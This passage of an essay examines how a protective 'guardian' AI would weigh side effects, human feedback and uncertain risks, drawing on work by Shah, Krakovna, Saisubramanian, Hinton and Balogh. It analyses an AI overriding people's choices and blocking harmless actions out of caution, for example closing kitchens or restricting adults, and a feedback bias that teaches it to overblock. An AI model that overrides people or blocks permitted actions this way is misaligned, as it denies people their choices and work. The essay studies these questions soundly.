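The train example is also evidence that this method avoids the interference Krakovna and colleagues expected, but it is only one simple case. Shah and colleagues themselves say that the inferred reward is very likely to rank the starting state highest, because the algorithm assumes that Alice was pursuing her goals when she arrived there.

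In the sushi restaurant, an uneaten dish on the belt looks the same whether the customer wants to eat it or admire it. A stack of empty plates would show that the customer wants to eat it. But when somebody makes a choice for the first time, such as demolishing a family home, there is no such evidence beforehand, and the robot would see only a house that people had kept standing for years.

The method can also fail to protect. Alice had no reason to go near the last vase in the table, so finding it intact was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. The robot knew where Alice had started. If it had to allow for every possible starting point, it would also consider routes on which she might have broken the vase. A guardian would face both problems with a new technology, because the past contains little evidence of whether people want it or would regret it. The algorithm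 also had a perfect model of how these small worlds work, and Shah and colleagues chose the features by hand.

### Learning from human feedback

People could also judge examples of an agent's behavior, and a program could learn a penalty that predicts their judgments in new situations. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, used feedback for agents unaware of their side effects, such as one that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. Their agent puts its assigned task first and gives up task performance to avoid side effects only within a fixed allowance, called the *slack*.

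This order would be a problem for a guardian because its assigned task is protection. In the previous section's example with γ = 0.999, the guardian expected 909 points if it imposed controls and 500 if it left people free. Feedback in favor of freedom could change its decision only if the slack were at least 45 percent.

Krakovna and colleagues said it was unclear how well an agent could learn to avoid side effects from human oversight. They expected this to depend on the variety of situations in which people give feedback and on how well the agent generalizes from them. They thought a built-in penalty would be more reliable and suggested using it as a starting point for what the agent learns from people. Holtman pointed out that even a simple "do not like" button conveys a lot of information about values, because its owner draws on everything they know when deciding whether to press it.

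A guardian would probably get lopsided feedback. If it fails to stop a fire, people see the damage. If it stops a harmless diner because it expected a fire, people see a restaurant that did not burn down and may thank the guardian. They would correct missed disasters more reliably than false alarms, so the guardian would learn to block too much.

### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed something close to a protective mandate. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) reports that Hinton suggested in August 2025 that AI should have "maternal instincts", and in an October 2026 lecture that it should relate to people as a mother relates to her child. In November 2025, Hinton said that people have to make AI "care about us more than it cares about itself".

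Unlike an agent with a default filter, a mother protects her child from dangers she did not create. She also stops a small child from doing many things the child wants to do. That is appropriate for a toddler, but Hinton's proposal also covers adults.

An AI would first have to learn to care, and Balogh built a formal model of that learning. A "mother" network trains a "child" network in a small simulated world where people become thirsty and ask for water. The child has two steps to respond, in which it can hand over water, replace poisoned water, or earn a reward by doing its own work.

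In this model, failing to help counts as harm. An unanswered request, which Balogh calls a *lapse*, gets a grade of 0.2. Poisoning gets 0, and anything harmless gets 1. The child looks ahead to what each action would lead to and may choose only actions graded at least 0.5, if there are any. Suppose somebody has asked for water, two steps remain, and the water is poisoned. If the child does its own work first, nobody is harmed yet, but too little time is left to replace the water and deliver it. Working therefore gets 0.2, and the child has to replace the water at once. With an inaction baseline, the child could have ignored the request without a penalty, because the person would have gone thirsty by default.

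The rule is a veto because a large enough reward can outweigh any penalty. If helping earns three points and harm loses 100, the child prefers its own work once that work is worth more than 103 points. The veto holds however large the reward is. The trained networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes, even with a large reward for their own work. In 54 of these episodes, someone went without water because the episode began too late for the child to help safely.

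The model does not cover people who refuse help. Nobody in it can decline water or withdraw a request, and giving clean water to someone who never asked counts as harmless whether or not they want it. People have some control, because the child has no obligation to help them until they ask. They would lose that control if a guardian responded to danger instead of requests.

The veto makes this omission more serious because it puts the listed harms ahead of everything else, so a wish to be left alone would never outweigh a lapse. A designer could add unwanted help to the list, but Balogh notes that a new kind of harm requires a new set of checks. Even a small extension, in which two people ask for water at once, made the old grades unreliable, and they allowed some unsafe actions.

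In an experiment relevant to overprotection, Balogh had the mother teach a rule that was too cautious in one place and too lax in another. A child that could not revise what it had learned kept both mistakes, while one that continued to learn from what happened to the recipients corrected both. This is encouraging, but the child could only correct mistakes about harms on the list. Balogh also tested a version that preserves its judgments by checking them against a fixed table, and warns that it "preserves a wrong table as faithfully as a right one".

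### How many harmless choices to block

Even a guardian with good values would have to act on uncertain predictions. Suppose it counts a restaurant fire as a loss of 1,000 points, and closing the kitchen for a day as a loss of six because nobody can eat there. It does best to close the kitchen whenever the chance of a fire that day is above about 0.6 percent. At that level of risk, only about one closure in 167 prevents a fire. If it counts the fire as a loss of a million points, the threshold falls to about six in a million, and only about one closure in 167,000 prevents a fire.

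Someone who favors a protective AI can accept these numbers. By the guardian's own figures, the kitchen closures do less harm than the fires, and closures can be reversed, unlike extinction. Hinton said the only way he could currently see for people to coexist with superintelligent AI was to make it care about them. But as the stakes rise, a weaker suspicion is enough to justify a block. If the loss is extinction, a guardian could find a reason to stop almost anything, and one mistaken estimate could restrict everyone at once.

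The opposing view is that an AI should be responsible only for its own effects. In the comments on her post, Krakovna said that specifying what should happen usually requires human input for each environment, which impact measures try to avoid. Turner asked how anyone would know what should happen. An AI responsible only for its own effects can be completely wrong about the diner without harming them, because it has no reason to act on its opinion. It would still avoid causing disasters itself. On AXRP, Krakovna said that many of the catastrophes people fear from AI can be seen as side effects, such as turning the Earth into paperclips to make as many as possible.

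The drawback of this view is that the AI stands by during the collision. This becomes more serious as people come to rely on AI. A driver may pay less attention because there is an AI in the car, and if the AI then does nothing, the driver is worse off than without it.

A designer could try to combine the two views by giving the AI a short list of harms to prevent and an inaction-baseline penalty for everything else. On an ordinary day, the kitchen would stay open if the AI did nothing, so the AI would lose reward for closing it (the six points in the example could come from such a penalty). With a truncated measure, the AI would lose no reward for taking an arsonist's matches, because the restaurant would otherwise have burned down. For the same reason, it would lose none for closing the kitchen once it was certain that a fire was coming. The penalty would therefore protect people's choices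 on ordinary days but not in an emergency, and the AI would still do nothing about a disaster missing from its list.
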